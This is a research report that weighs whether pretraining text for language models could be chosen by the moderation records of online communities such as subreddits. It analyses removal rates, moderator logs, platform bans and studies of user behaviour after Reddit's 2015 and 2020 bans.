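# Choosing Language Model Pretraining Data by the Moderation History of Online Communities

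## How training text is chosen and what online communities record about moderation

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the model's parameters. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant with the behaviour its developers chose.

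Developers currently choose pretraining text mostly by using automatic classifiers to judge one web page at a time. They could instead judge whole online communities. A developer would look at what a forum's moderators removed, whom they banned and any sanctions the host platform imposed on the forum itself, then keep, drop or weight everything its members wrote. Developers would do this in the hope that a model would pick up the habits of people in well-run communities.

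### From web crawl to training corpus

Most pretraining text comes from the open web, and much of that from Common Crawl, an archive that automatic crawlers have been filling since 2008. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the archive holds around 250 billion pages and gains three to five billion more each month. Few developers now publish how they process this material, but the Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process for one family of models. The team began with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents. They used simple rules to drop spam and adult sites, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Web pages from that pool supplied about 76% of the roughly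 six trillion tokens in the final mix, and academic papers and code made up most of the rest.

Developers next train a document classifier, a small program that learns to tell positive examples, meaning text they want more of, from negative examples, usually a random sample of the web. The classifier scores every page in the pool by its resemblance to the positive examples, and the developers keep the pages above a threshold. The usual tool is fastText, which represents a text as the average of numerical vectors for its words and short word sequences. This method is crude but fast enough to run over billions of pages.

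The positive examples used to train a classifier determine what "quality" means. One widely used classifier comes from DataComp-LM (DCLM), a benchmark for training data. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), its positive examples combine synthetic instructions and answers with the top-voted answers from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Pages therefore score well for resembling helpful question-answering and, in part, for resembling what that forum's voters liked.

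Developers have moved from yes-or-no thresholds towards graded weights. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pages into 24 topics and split each topic into 20 quality tiers. In their example, they drop the bottom 40% of pages and include the top 5% seven times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) also describes using a classifier, tiers and repetition. Its classifier made training on English web text 1.35 times as compute-efficient as DCLM's did, so better page-level scoring can still improve training.

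Ostendorff (2026) points out in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* that these scores depend only on the words of the page. Some corpora also select by source, by excluding websites on a blocklist or including links that Reddit users upvoted, but the documented methods don't use moderation records. For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) read 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the methods for filtering out harmful text into eight types. These include toxicity classifiers, word lists and blocklists, but none of them uses a community's moderation history.

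### Who moderates, and what trace it leaves

In this report, a community is an online space with its own members and rules, such as a message board, a server on the chat platform Discord, or a subreddit (a topic forum on Reddit). Most of the relevant research concerns Reddit, which had over a million subreddits by 2018.

Volunteers do most of the moderation on Reddit. They write a subreddit's rules, remove or approve posts and comments, and ban users from that subreddit, but they have no power outside it. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) contrasts this with Instagram and X, where commercial moderators enforce each platform's central set of rules. Volunteers also configure Reddit's AutoModerator, which can remove or flag a post because it contains a listed word, links to a listed website or comes from a particular user. Ordinary members vote posts up or down, which changes how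 prominent a post is without removing it.

Platform staff have authority over communities and their moderators. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report*, filed with the state of California for the third quarter of 2023, describes a sitewide policy that the company enforces and community rules that it leaves to moderators. Staff can suspend an account across the whole site. They can also ban a community, which closes it, or quarantine it, which keeps it open behind a warning and limits its visibility. According to Social Media Today, Reddit removed about 21,900 subreddits for policy violations in 2019 and quarantined 256. *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024) describes a similar arrangement on Wikipedia and Discord, where members do the daily moderation under the platform's rules.

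Outsiders can reconstruct part of this activity. For *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues saved Reddit comments as people posted them and looked each one up again 24 hours later. Reddit replaced a comment's text with "removed" if a moderator had taken it down and "deleted" if its author had. After cleaning, the team had 2.8 million removed comments from 100 subreddits over ten months. The "removed" marker doesn't show whether a person or AutoModerator acted, and the method works only if somebody saved the comments before they were taken down. Most removals happen within a day, so a web crawler that arrives later will mostly collect text that moderators left up.

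Moderation logs are richer, but they are public only where a community has chosen to publish them. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) covers five years of logs from 24 such subreddits, mostly political or controversial ones. The logs contain 4.3 million removals and approvals, and bots made 44.1% of them. Moderators contradicted each other in about one case in seven. In 93% of the disputed cases that a bot opened and a human closed, the bot removed the content and a human approved it next. A raw count of removals therefore includes many that the community's moderators reversed. Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments came with an explanation that the researchers could interpret.

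### What a disposition is

A disposition is a stable tendency in how a model responds. It differs from knowledge, such as knowing the capital of Australia, and from capability, such as being able to write a sorting program. When a user points out a real bug in that program, one model may tend to admit the mistake and another may not, even if they have equal knowledge and skill. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) makes the same distinction: accuracy tests and leaderboards measure what a model can do but not how it responds under uncertainty or social pressure.

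*EigenBench* (2025) tested five models, each under five instructions about what character to adopt, and compared scores based on the models' judgements of one another. The underlying model accounted for 21% of the variation in scores and the instruction for 79%. This suggests that models have some stable tendencies that training data could influence, though a short instruction mattered much more in this test.

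A model's description of itself may not match its behavior. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) therefore measures dispositions by presenting 25 models with 2,300 situations and classifying what they recommend in free text, instead of asking them whether they are, for example, impulsive.

### The proposal

Albalak and colleagues break every method of data selection into two parts. A utility function gives each text a number, and a selection mechanism turns that number into a count of copies: zero to filter the text out, one to keep it, more to repeat it. They note that developers who mix data often give a single utility to a whole subset, such as all books. Community-level selection does this with the community as the subset and its moderation history as the basis for the number:

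weight(x) = w(H(c)) for every document x from community c

Here H(c) is the moderation history of community c up to a fixed date: its removals, user bans and rules, and any sanctions that the platform imposed on it. The function w turns that history into a sampling weight of zero or more. Zero excludes the community, 0.5 takes a random half of its text, 1 takes everything once and 2 takes everything twice. If n(c) is the amount of text in community c, that community's share of the training text is

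share(c) = w(H(c)) × n(c) ÷ the sum of w(H(k)) × n(k) over all communities k

Suppose three imaginary forums have 10, 30 and 60 million tokens and are given weights of 2, 1 and 0. They then contribute 20, 30 and 0 million tokens. The smallest forum's share of the text rises from 10% to 40%. The middle forum's share rises from 30% to 60%, even with a weight of 1, because excluding a large community raises the share of those that remain.

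The formula does not use the text of individual documents, so a kind and careful post from an excluded forum is lost, and an insult that moderators missed in a favoured forum is included twice. A developer could multiply w by an ordinary document score to catch the insult, but this would not restore the careful post, because its weight would still be zero. The formula also does not specify which facts should raise or lower w. A high removal rate, for example, can come from strict moderators or from unruly members.

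Choosing text by a community's moderation history is imprecise, but it is attractive because some dispositions show only across an exchange. Suppose one person makes a claim about a medical trial, another replies that the trial had no control group, and the first writes, "You're right, I misread it." The last comment counts as a concession only because of the two before it, and as a habit only if people in that forum regularly do the same. A classifier that scores single comments can't take either fact into account. A community's record might carry some trace of both if its moderators have spent years removing abuse and banning people who argue in bad faith.

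This argument is weaker than it looks. A crawled page often contains a whole thread, so a document classifier may well have the entire exchange as input. A fastText classifier would still learn little from the exchange, because averaging the words discards most of the information about who answered whom, but a more powerful classifier could use the order of the comments. Moderation can also work against the habit in question. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found groups of subreddits whose moderators tend to remove comments that only express thanks or acknowledge a good point, presumably as clutter, so strict moderation there removes small concessions as well as abuse.

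### Five premises

The case for the proposal depends on five claims, each of which could fail while the others hold.

1. Moderation history predicts the character of surviving text. There is evidence that removed text differs from the rest. Chandrasekharan and colleagues trained a classifier for each of their 100 subreddits on equal numbers of removed and surviving comments, and these reached an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed removals and false alarms) of 71.4%. That is a real difference with a lot of overlap. But it is a difference *within* each subreddit, and the proposal needs one between communities: those with better records must have better text left over.

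2. A model that trains on this text acquires the disposition. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) sets out a hypothesis that would explain how. Since a writer's traits and values help to predict what he or she writes next, a model learns to simulate the writers in its corpus, and post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many of them. Researchers can test this by changing the corpus. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) does so and gives the resulting models a personality test of eight thousand multiple-choice questions. Such a test can detect a shift in answers, but free-form behaviour would be better evidence of a disposition.

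3. The effect survives post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers partial support. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, and researchers can push the model along it to strengthen the trait. Vectors taken from a model during pretraining still steered the finished assistant, although each stage of post-training changed how they showed. This means that the machinery for a trait persists. Whether the assistant keeps the *amount* of civility that its corpus gave it is a separate matter.

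4. The community label adds information that a document classifier lacks. The closest measurement concerns websites. Ostendorff scored three million pages from about 530,000 hosts (individual web addresses such as a newspaper's site) with ten classifiers, and between 43% and 62% of the variation in scores lay between hosts. Knowing the source of a page therefore tells a developer a good deal about its likely score. It does not follow that the source adds anything once the developer *has* the score, and that is what the proposal requires. Hosts are also much coarser than communities, as all of Reddit's subreddits share one site.

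5. The loss of speakers and viewpoints is acceptable or can be repaired. Excluding a community removes everyone in it, including members whom no moderator ever sanctioned. Page-level filters already have uneven effects: Stranisci and Hardmeier found that filters against harmful text removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. How much loss is acceptable is partly a question of values, so evidence about who disappears can inform the answer without settling it.

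The proposal fails if any of the first three premises is false. If only the fourth is false, the proposal works, but a developer could get the same result with a page-level classifier while discarding less good text.

No known study tests the whole process, from sorting communities by moderation history, through pretraining and post-training, to measuring the assistant's dispositions. The closest is *ComPO* (2024), which used Reddit communities to teach models about differing preferences. Supplying the subreddit's name during preference tuning, a form of post-training, substantially improved the model's performance, so a community's name can carry information that a model can use. But *ComPO* used the name to tailor answers to each community's tastes, not to choose which communities a model should learn from, and it did not change the pretraining corpus.

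## What removal rates and bans reveal about a community's text

The proposal's first premise is that communities with better moderation records leave better text behind. Removed comments show what moderators object to, but a developer needs to know what the remaining comments are like, and that is harder to infer from removals than it looks.

### Three levels of norms

Chandrasekharan and colleagues used their dataset of removed comments to work out which norms subreddits share. They used each subreddit's classifier to predict whether its moderators would also have removed the comments removed from all the other subreddits. An algorithm then grouped the subreddits whose classifiers made similar predictions. Three people read examples of comments that each group would remove and named the norm that the comments broke.

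Eight norms, which the team called macro norms, were common to almost the whole site, meaning that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers predicted that comments that broke them would be removed. They forbid personal attacks, misogynistic slurs, racist or homophobic hate speech, pornographic links, attacks on Reddit itself, abuse or criticism of moderators, telling people that they are too sensitive, and, depending on the subreddit, hostile comments about Donald Trump or his opponents.

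Another 21 norms, the meso norms, held only within groups of subreddits. Moderators in the group that includes r/science and r/AskHistorians remove jokes, personal reactions and small talk. Those in another group remove heavy hedging and Wikipedia links used to support an argument. A norm against hostility towards Muslims and immigrants appeared only at this level, in a group of three subreddits. The last 15 norms, the micro norms, belonged to four subreddits that resembled no others. For example, moderators of r/askscience remove half-remembered school science. Those of r/creepyPMs, a support forum, sometimes remove comments from people who sound unsure of their position.

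A developer who wants a civil model would care about most of the macro norms. The norms at the other two levels are mixed, and some work against dispositions a developer might want, such as expressing uncertainty or citing a source. These labels are rough, because the annotators read comments without the surrounding conversation and could not name the norm behind 32 of the 100 topics they examined.

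Similar norms also don't imply similar communities. The largest group had 43 subreddits, including r/The_Donald, r/hillaryclinton, r/politics and r/depression. Their moderators seem to object to much the same things, but that is weak evidence of how often members do them.

### How much moderators miss

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022), Park, Seering and Bernstein estimated how many violations of the eight macro norms stay up. They studied 97 of the same 100 subreddits because the other three no longer existed.

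They first trained a new classifier for each subreddit and flagged any surviving comment that at least 80 of the 97 classifiers would remove. They set this bar low to catch nearly all violations, though it also caught many innocent comments. Crowd workers who had passed a training test then judged a sample of the flagged comments, each by a majority vote of three. About one in five was a violation. One of the researchers also read comments below the bar and found violations in about 1% of them. To turn these samples into estimates, the team simulated every subreddit a thousand times, redrawing the comments and the human labels each time, and used the spread of the results to measure uncertainty.

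In one simulation of r/videos, the classifiers flagged 25% of comments, and about 20% of those were violations. The other 75% were assigned a violation rate of 1%. By this calculation, violations made up about 5.8% of surviving comments (0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.01).

Across all 97 subreddits, violations made up 6.25% of surviving comments in 2016–17 (95% confidence interval 5.36% to 7.13%) and 4.28% in December 2020 (2.50% to 6.26%). Moderators had removed only 4.86% of violations in the first period and 10.54% in the second. In 2016–17 they removed about 35% of comments with pornographic links and 26% of those that abused or criticised moderators, but only about 4% of misogynistic or vulgar comments and 4% of inflammatory political ones. AutoModerator can easily match the address of a pornographic site, but many insults are harder to match because they use ordinary words.

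In 2016–17, violations made up 14.5% of surviving comments in r/politics and 10.1% in r/atheism, but only 1.1% in r/science and 0.9% in r/AskHistorians. The lowest figures are close to the minimum the method can produce. It applies the 1% rate to unflagged comments in every subreddit, so a subreddit in which annotators confirmed no violations would still score nearly 1%. The rate in r/depression was also 1.1%, although its removals had placed it in the same group as r/politics.

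Topic predicted much of this variation. With size and number of moderators held constant, subreddits about hobbies and occupations had about an eighth as many surviving violations as general-interest ones, and political subreddits had nearly twice as many. Subreddits with more moderators per comment also had fewer surviving violations. Some political and sexual subreddits tolerate comments that break a macro norm, and the method counts these comments as missed, but excluding those subreddits only lowers the overall rate to 5.26%.

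By a rough calculation from these figures, removal itself changed the text little. Park and colleagues counted about 253 million surviving comments in 2016–17, of which 6.25%, or 15.8 million, were violations. If moderators caught 4.86% of all violations, they removed about another 0.8 million. The collection of removed comments held 2.8 million, so only around three in ten removed comments broke a macro norm. The rest presumably broke local rules, were spam or were removed by mistake. Removing those 0.8 million violations lowered the share of violations from roughly 6.5% to 6.25%.

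Most of the gap between r/science and r/politics must come from what people post, unless the moderators of r/science are many times more thorough than average. Moderation could still cause some of that difference by deterring people or driving them away, but removal counts can't measure this.

### Criteria that the posted rules leave out

A community's posted rules are a poor substitute for its removals when a developer wants to learn its standards. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) tested how well various models could tell removed comments from surviving ones in the 2016–17 data. ChatGPT scored an F1 of 0.70 when given the subreddit's name and 0.68 when given its rules. A much smaller model trained on each subreddit's own removals scored 0.81. The same kind of model trained on many subreddits together, without their names, scored 0.73, so some of what it needed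 to learn was specific to individual subreddits.

The team extracted these unstated criteria by training a model variant for each subreddit that cuts a comment into two pieces, scores each piece separately and predicts removal from the sum. Because the variant is trained on fragments, it can also score a single word or phrase. The team used it to build a table that rates, from 0 to 1, how strongly each phrase predicts removal in each subreddit. "Trump" scored 1.00 in r/Games and 0.58 in r/politics. In r/fantasyfootball, "should I use" was a strong sign of removal, probably because the subreddit bans threads about a member's own team. Names of games and companies scored high in r/Games, and when the researchers read the comments, they found that moderators had often removed criticism of game companies, a pattern that would be hard to infer from a rule about civility or low-quality posts.

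The team generated 50 comments that contained the word "mod" but did not criticise anyone, and 16 of 60 subreddit classifiers predicted removal for all 50. The team then checked the real comments in its data. Moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments that mentioned "mod" in 16% of subreddits, and more than 80% in 34%.

Those percentages overstate the real rate because the researchers built their dataset with equal numbers of removed and surviving comments. They put Reddit's usual removal rate at about 5%, or one removal for every 19 survivors. A comment type with nine removals for every survivor in the balanced data would therefore have nine removals for every 19 survivors on the site, a removal rate of 32%. The 80% threshold corresponds to about 17%. Both rates are still several times the usual one, and they are consistent with the 26% that Park and colleagues found for comments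 that abuse or criticise moderators.

Such removals are a small share of the total. For *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance*, Weld, Leibmann and colleagues (2024) collected 263,657 removed posts and comments from 100 randomly chosen subreddits. The average subreddit removed 102 that didn't mention moderators for every one that did. Both findings can hold, since members rarely mention moderators at all. But the surviving text of some communities will contain less criticism of the people in charge than members wrote, and a developer who favoured those communities for their strictness would also be favouring text with some of that criticism missing.

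These criteria may be less hidden than they seem. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) studied removed posts and found that criteria written out in words predicted removals almost as well as anything else did. On r/Jokes, the written criteria scored 0.904 and a combined model scored 0.923. Pooling several subreddits made their criteria look harder to put into words than they were, because differences between communities then looked like criteria that can't be stated. This is compatible with the failure of the posted rules, because a standard may be easy to state even if nobody has written it in the sidebar.

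The same paper found that some classifiers had partly learned to tell when a post was written, because the removed and surviving posts came from different periods. Correcting this lowered their scores by 0.02 to 0.03. Kim and colleagues' results may have a similar problem, because their removed comments span ten months and the surviving ones come from October and November 2016, around a presidential election.

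### Why a removal rate is ambiguous

Suppose that a share v of the comments people post in a community are violations, and that moderators remove a share d of those violations. Assume for now that they never remove an acceptable comment. Then

removal rate = v × d

violations as a share of surviving text = v(1 − d) ÷ (1 − vd)

The second formula divides the number of violations that moderators missed by the number of comments still up. In community A, 5% of comments are violations and moderators catch 20% of them, so they remove 1% of all comments, and 4.0% of the remaining comments are violations. In community B, 20% of comments are violations but moderators catch 90% of them, so they remove 18% of all comments, and only 2.4% of the remaining comments are violations. Community B's removal rate is 18 times community A's, but its remaining text is cleaner.

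A developer can't fix this just by preferring high removal rates. Community C also removes 1% of its comments, but 10% of its comments are violations and moderators catch a tenth of them, so 9.1% of its surviving text is violations. If r is the removal rate, the second formula becomes (v − r) ÷ (1 − r), and r alone doesn't determine v. To estimate v, the developer would have to sample the community's text and have people judge it. That sample would directly show the share of violations in the surviving text, so the developer would no longer need the removal rate.

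Wrongful removals make matters worse. If moderators also remove a share w of acceptable comments, then

removal rate = vd + (1 − v)w

violations as a share of surviving text = v(1 − d) ÷ (1 − vd − (1 − v)w)

Community D has the same members and the same catch rate as A, but its moderators also remove 18% of acceptable comments.

| Community | Violations posted (v) | Violations caught (d) | Acceptable comments removed (w) | Removal rate | Violations in surviving text |
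|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 20% | 0% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| B | 20% | 90% | 0% | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 0% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| D | 5% | 20% | 18% | 18.1% | 4.9% |

D's removal rate matches B's, but its surviving text has twice the share of violations. That share is also slightly higher than in A's surviving text, because removing acceptable comments concentrates the violations that remain. When w equals d, moderation has the same effect as removing comments at random, so the surviving text has the same share of violations as what people posted. When w is larger than d, the surviving text has a higher share than what people posted.

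Whether a removal is "wrongful" depends on what the developer is trying to measure. A moderator of r/AskHistorians who deletes a friendly joke is applying the subreddit's norms correctly, but for a developer measuring hostility, that removal belongs in w. Removals of this sort are common. Xin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Community Rules Be Reflected in Online Content Moderation*, collected posts from ten fashion and ten gaming subreddits in the autumn of 2022 and checked them two months later. Moderators had acted on 35% of the fashion posts and 13% of the gaming posts. The fashion subreddits had rules about photographs, sales and what a post must include, which give moderators more reasons to remove posts, so the higher rate probably doesn't mean that people who discuss fashion are nearly three times as hostile as people who discuss video games.

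Other removals are clearly mistakes. In the public logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, AutoModerator removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren". It removed another whose writer had jokingly called himself a "europoor", because the word was on a list of racist terms. Moderators in some subreddits let similar errors stand, including the removal of comments whose writers had called themselves idiots. Nearly 40% of the comments were in the logs because moderators had put a whole thread under review, so the action can't be used to judge the individual comment. Political bias among moderators would also add to w and skew which views survive.

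### What a ban adds

When a platform bans a community, its staff have judged the whole community, which is closer to the judgment needed to select data by community. But a ban is hard to interpret without knowing the reason for it. The three subreddits missing from Park and colleagues' study were r/The_Donald, r/Incels and r/soccerstreams. The first two were notorious for hostility, but the third existed to share links to football broadcasts, and its problem was more likely copyright. A rule that excluded all closed communities would treat all three the same way.

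These cases also show that removal counts can be badly misleading. Of the 100 subreddits in the 2016–17 data, r/The_Donald had the most removed comments, with 184,168. A developer who treated a high removal count as evidence of diligent moderation would have ranked it first.

Bans of whole communities also can't be used to rank the communities that remain open, which is most of the task if the aim is to weight communities and not just exclude a few. Counting bans of individual users could help, but that count, like a count of removals, rises with both the number of offenders and the moderators' strictness. Natural experiments can address the separate question of how bans affect discussion elsewhere.

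### Signals of approval

Removals record only what moderators dislike, and moderators leave developers little evidence of what a community likes. Lambert, Mok and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mind Your Ps and Qs* that Reddit gives moderators many tools for punishing and few for rewarding. An "approve" in a moderation log often means only that a moderator reviewed a reported comment and left it up. Lambert and colleagues built a tool that helps moderators find and reward good contributions, but they tested it with only five moderators, and no large record of such rewards exists.

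Votes are far more plentiful than removals. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) examined highly upvoted comments from 2022 and sorted the values they express into the same three levels as the removal norms. Only humour and relatability were common to the whole site. Respect, helpfulness, empathy and accuracy appeared only in groups of communities, and openness and dissent only in particular ones. Upvotes across Reddit therefore mainly show that people found a comment funny or familiar. They also carry some information about civility. In Park and colleagues' 2020 sample, violating comments had an average score of 6.1, against 12.2 for comments overall, though the average violation still had more upvotes than downvotes. Votes also apply to single comments, so a developer can use them without judging communities.

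Asking members is more direct. Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022), in *What Makes Online Communities 'Better'?*, surveyed 2,769 Reddit users about 2,151 subreddits. They asked about nine values, including the quality of content, trustworthiness, inclusion, democracy and safety, which they defined as the absence of offensive or harassing behaviour. Members generally put quality first, but safety ranked as the most important value in 171 communities and the least important in 176. Members of the same community disagreed 47% more about its current safety than about the current state of the other values. An average rating can therefore hide a minority that has a much worse time than everyone else, and people who had already left a community would not have rated it.

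Moderators also rated safety as more important than other members did, and were much less keen on giving members a say in moderation. A moderation history therefore mostly reflects the preferences of a small group.

Surveys are too slow and expensive to cover every forum in a training corpus, so Weld and colleagues tried to predict the answers from public data about each community and its members. Their model distinguished communities in the top quarter on a given value from those in the bottom quarter with an average AUC of 0.667, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Expanding the model from 14 features to 74 did not significantly improve it. This is discouraging for the proposal, because extreme cases should be easier to separate than those in the middle.

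Members also discuss their moderators in public, and these discussions cover many more communities. For their later study of how members perceive moderators, Weld and colleagues trained a language model to classify 1.89 million posts and comments from 8,477 subreddits as positive, neutral or negative about the community's own moderators. Its labels matched human labels 72% of the time. Negative comments outnumbered positive ones by more than four to one. Communities whose members had rated them as safer, more trustworthy and higher in quality spoke better of their moderators, so the measure tracks something a developer would care about.

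Stricter moderation goes with more negative talk about moderators in some communities and less in others. Outside news communities, the negative share of this talk rose from 26% where moderators removed up to 1% of content to 33% where they removed 2–3%. In news communities, it fell by about ten percentage points over the same range. Members of very small communities were also about six times as positive as members of huge ones. A developer who used this signal without adjusting for topic and size would mostly be selecting small hobby forums. The signal would also miss discussion in subreddits where moderators remove comments about themselves.

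### Which records a developer could obtain

Anyone with a copy of Reddit's comments can count the "removed" markers and calculate removal rates for thousands of communities, as Weld and colleagues did. The markers are enough to calculate r, but not v, d or w.

The 2016–17 collection is still the usual source of removed text, and Kim and colleagues were using it in 2025. Weld and colleagues gathered their removed posts and comments from 2017 and 2018 through Pushshift, a service that copied Reddit content soon after people posted it. In 2023 Reddit began charging for heavy use of its data interface and cut off Pushshift's access. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset of moderation actions, has no removed posts because they were unavailable. For removals, it includes only the comments around a known peak in removals in June 2022.

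Moderation logs come closest to a full history of a community's moderation, but researchers normally need permission from each community's moderators to see them. The 24 subreddits that Alipour and colleagues studied had made their logs public by inviting an account called publicmodlogs, which reposts them. Communities that choose to do this are unlikely to be typical. The researchers also discarded everything after November 2022 because the release of ChatGPT that month might have changed how moderators work.

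Moderators' public explanations provide more recent and broader data. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) found 11.8 million of them from 61,261 subreddits, posted between January 2021 and December 2025, in a copy of Reddit distributed by torrent. The explanations show who acted and often why. But the team could include a removal only if a moderator had posted a comment about it that named the user, so silent removals are missing, and a community whose moderators never explain their removals would appear to have no moderation history.

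The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine has saved old versions of rules and moderator lists. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) recovered 10,183 snapshots of the rules of 2,281 subreddits from January 2011 to July 2023. This covers a tiny fraction of the site's subreddits, with an average of about 4.5 snapshots each over twelve years.

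## Natural experiments: discourse after bans and quarantines

When Reddit bans or quarantines a community, researchers can compare what its members wrote before and after. These events are natural experiments because the platform, not the researcher, decides which communities to sanction. A developer could use them to learn whether text from a sanctioned community is worse than what the same people write elsewhere, and whether the date of the sanction separates the community's bad text from its good text.

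### What a before-and-after comparison can show

A simple comparison can credit a ban with changes that would have happened anyway. Three weeks after Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate in June 2015, for example, the company fired a popular employee, 2,278 subreddits shut down in protest, and activity fell across the site. Researchers therefore usually add a comparison group that escaped the sanction and subtract its change:

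effect = (sanctioned group after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

Difference-in-differences estimates the effect of a ban by subtracting the comparison group's change from the change among the banned forum's members. If the members go from 10 insults per thousand comments to 7, and the comparison group goes from 5 to 4, the estimated effect is −3 − (−1) = −2 insults per thousand comments.

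The subtraction works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the sanction. Researchers have randomised milder measures, such as posted rules, but platforms choose which forums to ban. They may act when a forum is at its worst and likely to calm down anyway. Outside events can also affect one group more than the other. Reddit's mass ban of 2020 came a month after the killing of George Floyd, when protests were changing what people argued about online. A ban may also affect the comparison group, if people in similar forums tone down their posts for fear that their forum will be banned next.

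Even a sound estimate of a ban's effect can combine four changes: the ban deletes text, some members leave the site, those who stay may write differently, and members may move to forums with other norms or to other sites.

A group's rate of hostile comments can fall by more than 60% after a ban even if nobody becomes more civil in any given setting. Suppose a hundred members each write 100 comments a month. They write 40 in a forum that Reddit is about to ban, where 20% of their comments are hostile, and 60 elsewhere on Reddit, where 5% are. Overall, 11% of their comments are hostile (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5). After the ban they keep writing the other 60, and their rate drops to 5% because the forum's comments are gone. If the ten most hostile members, whose rate outside the forum was 14%, also leave Reddit, the group's rate drops to 4%, which was already the other ninety's rate outside the forum.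 If the ninety then spend more time in subreddits about television, where only 3% of their comments are hostile, the rate drops again.

A data curator has to distinguish these four outcomes, even if a platform might count them all as success, because they affect different text. Deletion affects the forum's own archive, which can survive in old crawls. Departures reduce the amount of text former members produce but don't improve the rest. If members write differently, their later comments are better training text than their earlier ones. If they move, their text is now on another site, perhaps one the curator has never checked.

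### The 2015 bans

In the summer of 2015 Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked fat people and had about 150,000 subscribers, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum with about 20,000. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) followed everyone who had posted at least five times in either forum and paired each with a user of similar forums who had a similar account age, number of posts and karma (the running total of votes on a person's comments).

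Members of the banned forums were more likely than matched users to leave Reddit. About 21% of r/fatpeoplehate's members stopped posting, compared with 10% of their matched users. For r/CoonTown, the figures were 19% and 16%, and its members were also more likely to delete their accounts (21% compared with 13%).

To measure hate speech, the team used an algorithm to pick the 100 words most distinctive of each forum. People then read examples and kept only the words that Reddit users mostly used hatefully, 18 for r/fatpeoplehate and 23 for r/CoonTown. After the bans, the gap between members and their matches in the use of these words shrank by 91% and 81%, respectively. With the full 100-word lists, it shrank by 82% and 59%.

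Much of that drop probably comes from deleted text. The pre-ban figures appear to include members' posts in the two forums, and the word lists came from those forums, so closing them would have cut the count even if nobody had changed how they wrote.

A second analysis in the same paper avoids this problem. Chandrasekharan and colleagues looked at the subreddits where members of the banned forums at least doubled their activity after the bans, 1,201 for r/fatpeoplehate and 275 for r/CoonTown. They found no significant change in the use of hate words in these subreddits, either by the arriving members or by the people already there. The arriving members therefore did not detectably clean up their language. They may simply have kept their worst language for the banned forums.

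Saleem and Ruths (2018), in *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community*, compared 13,916 people who had commented in r/fatpeoplehate more than anywhere else with an equal number of random users. About 1.75 times as many former members as random users became inactive in the two months after the ban. Others tried to regroup in new subreddits, but Reddit's staff and volunteer moderators stopped them within a day or two.

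Saleem and Ruths also read 100 of the members' downvoted comments from each period. Thirteen of those from before the ban resembled the forum's fat-shaming, compared with 25 of those from after it. The sample is small and contains only downvoted comments, so it can't show how common such comments were overall. But the increase suggests that some of the forum's talk spread to places where readers objected to it.

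Both studies therefore measured departures well, but they give a curator little reason to treat the remaining members' later comments as better text than their earlier ones.

### The 2020 mass ban

On 29 June 2020 Reddit changed its rules to forbid hateful content and closed about 2,000 subreddits, including r/The_Donald and the left-wing r/ChapoTrapHouse. Reddit did not suspend their members, so researchers could follow those users across the rest of the site.

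*The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) studied almost 17,000 regulars of 15 of the largest banned forums, using 16 million of their comments from the seven months before and after the ban. It gave each comment a toxicity score, which is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a text is to be rude or hostile enough to drive people from a discussion. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) added a comparison group of similar size from r/AskReddit, r/worldnews and r/politics. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) used nearly every public Reddit comment from 2020 and counted slurs instead of scoring toxicity, because toxicity classifiers also give high scores to ordinary swearing.

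All three measured changes in what members wrote outside the banned forums, so deleted text doesn't inflate their results.

| | Cima and colleagues, 2024 | Cima and colleagues, 2025 | Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former members | 16,828 regulars of 15 forums | The same people | 189,950 people who had commented in any of 112 forums |
| Comparison group | None | 16,955 users of three large subreddits | All other commenters |
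| Left Reddit | 15.6% | 15.6%, against about 2% of the comparison group | No more than in the comparison group |
| Change among those who stayed | Median toxicity down 6.6% | Mean toxicity down 4.1% | Slurs down by 0.30 to 0.38 per thousand comments |

The 6.6% drop comes from comparing the same people before and after, so departures can't explain it, although those who left had been more toxic than those who stayed. The change is small in absolute terms, with the median toxicity score falling from 0.137 to 0.128. In the later study, the mean fell from 0.147 to 0.141, while the comparison group's fell from 0.120 to 0.119. Former members were still clearly more toxic than the comparison group after the ban.

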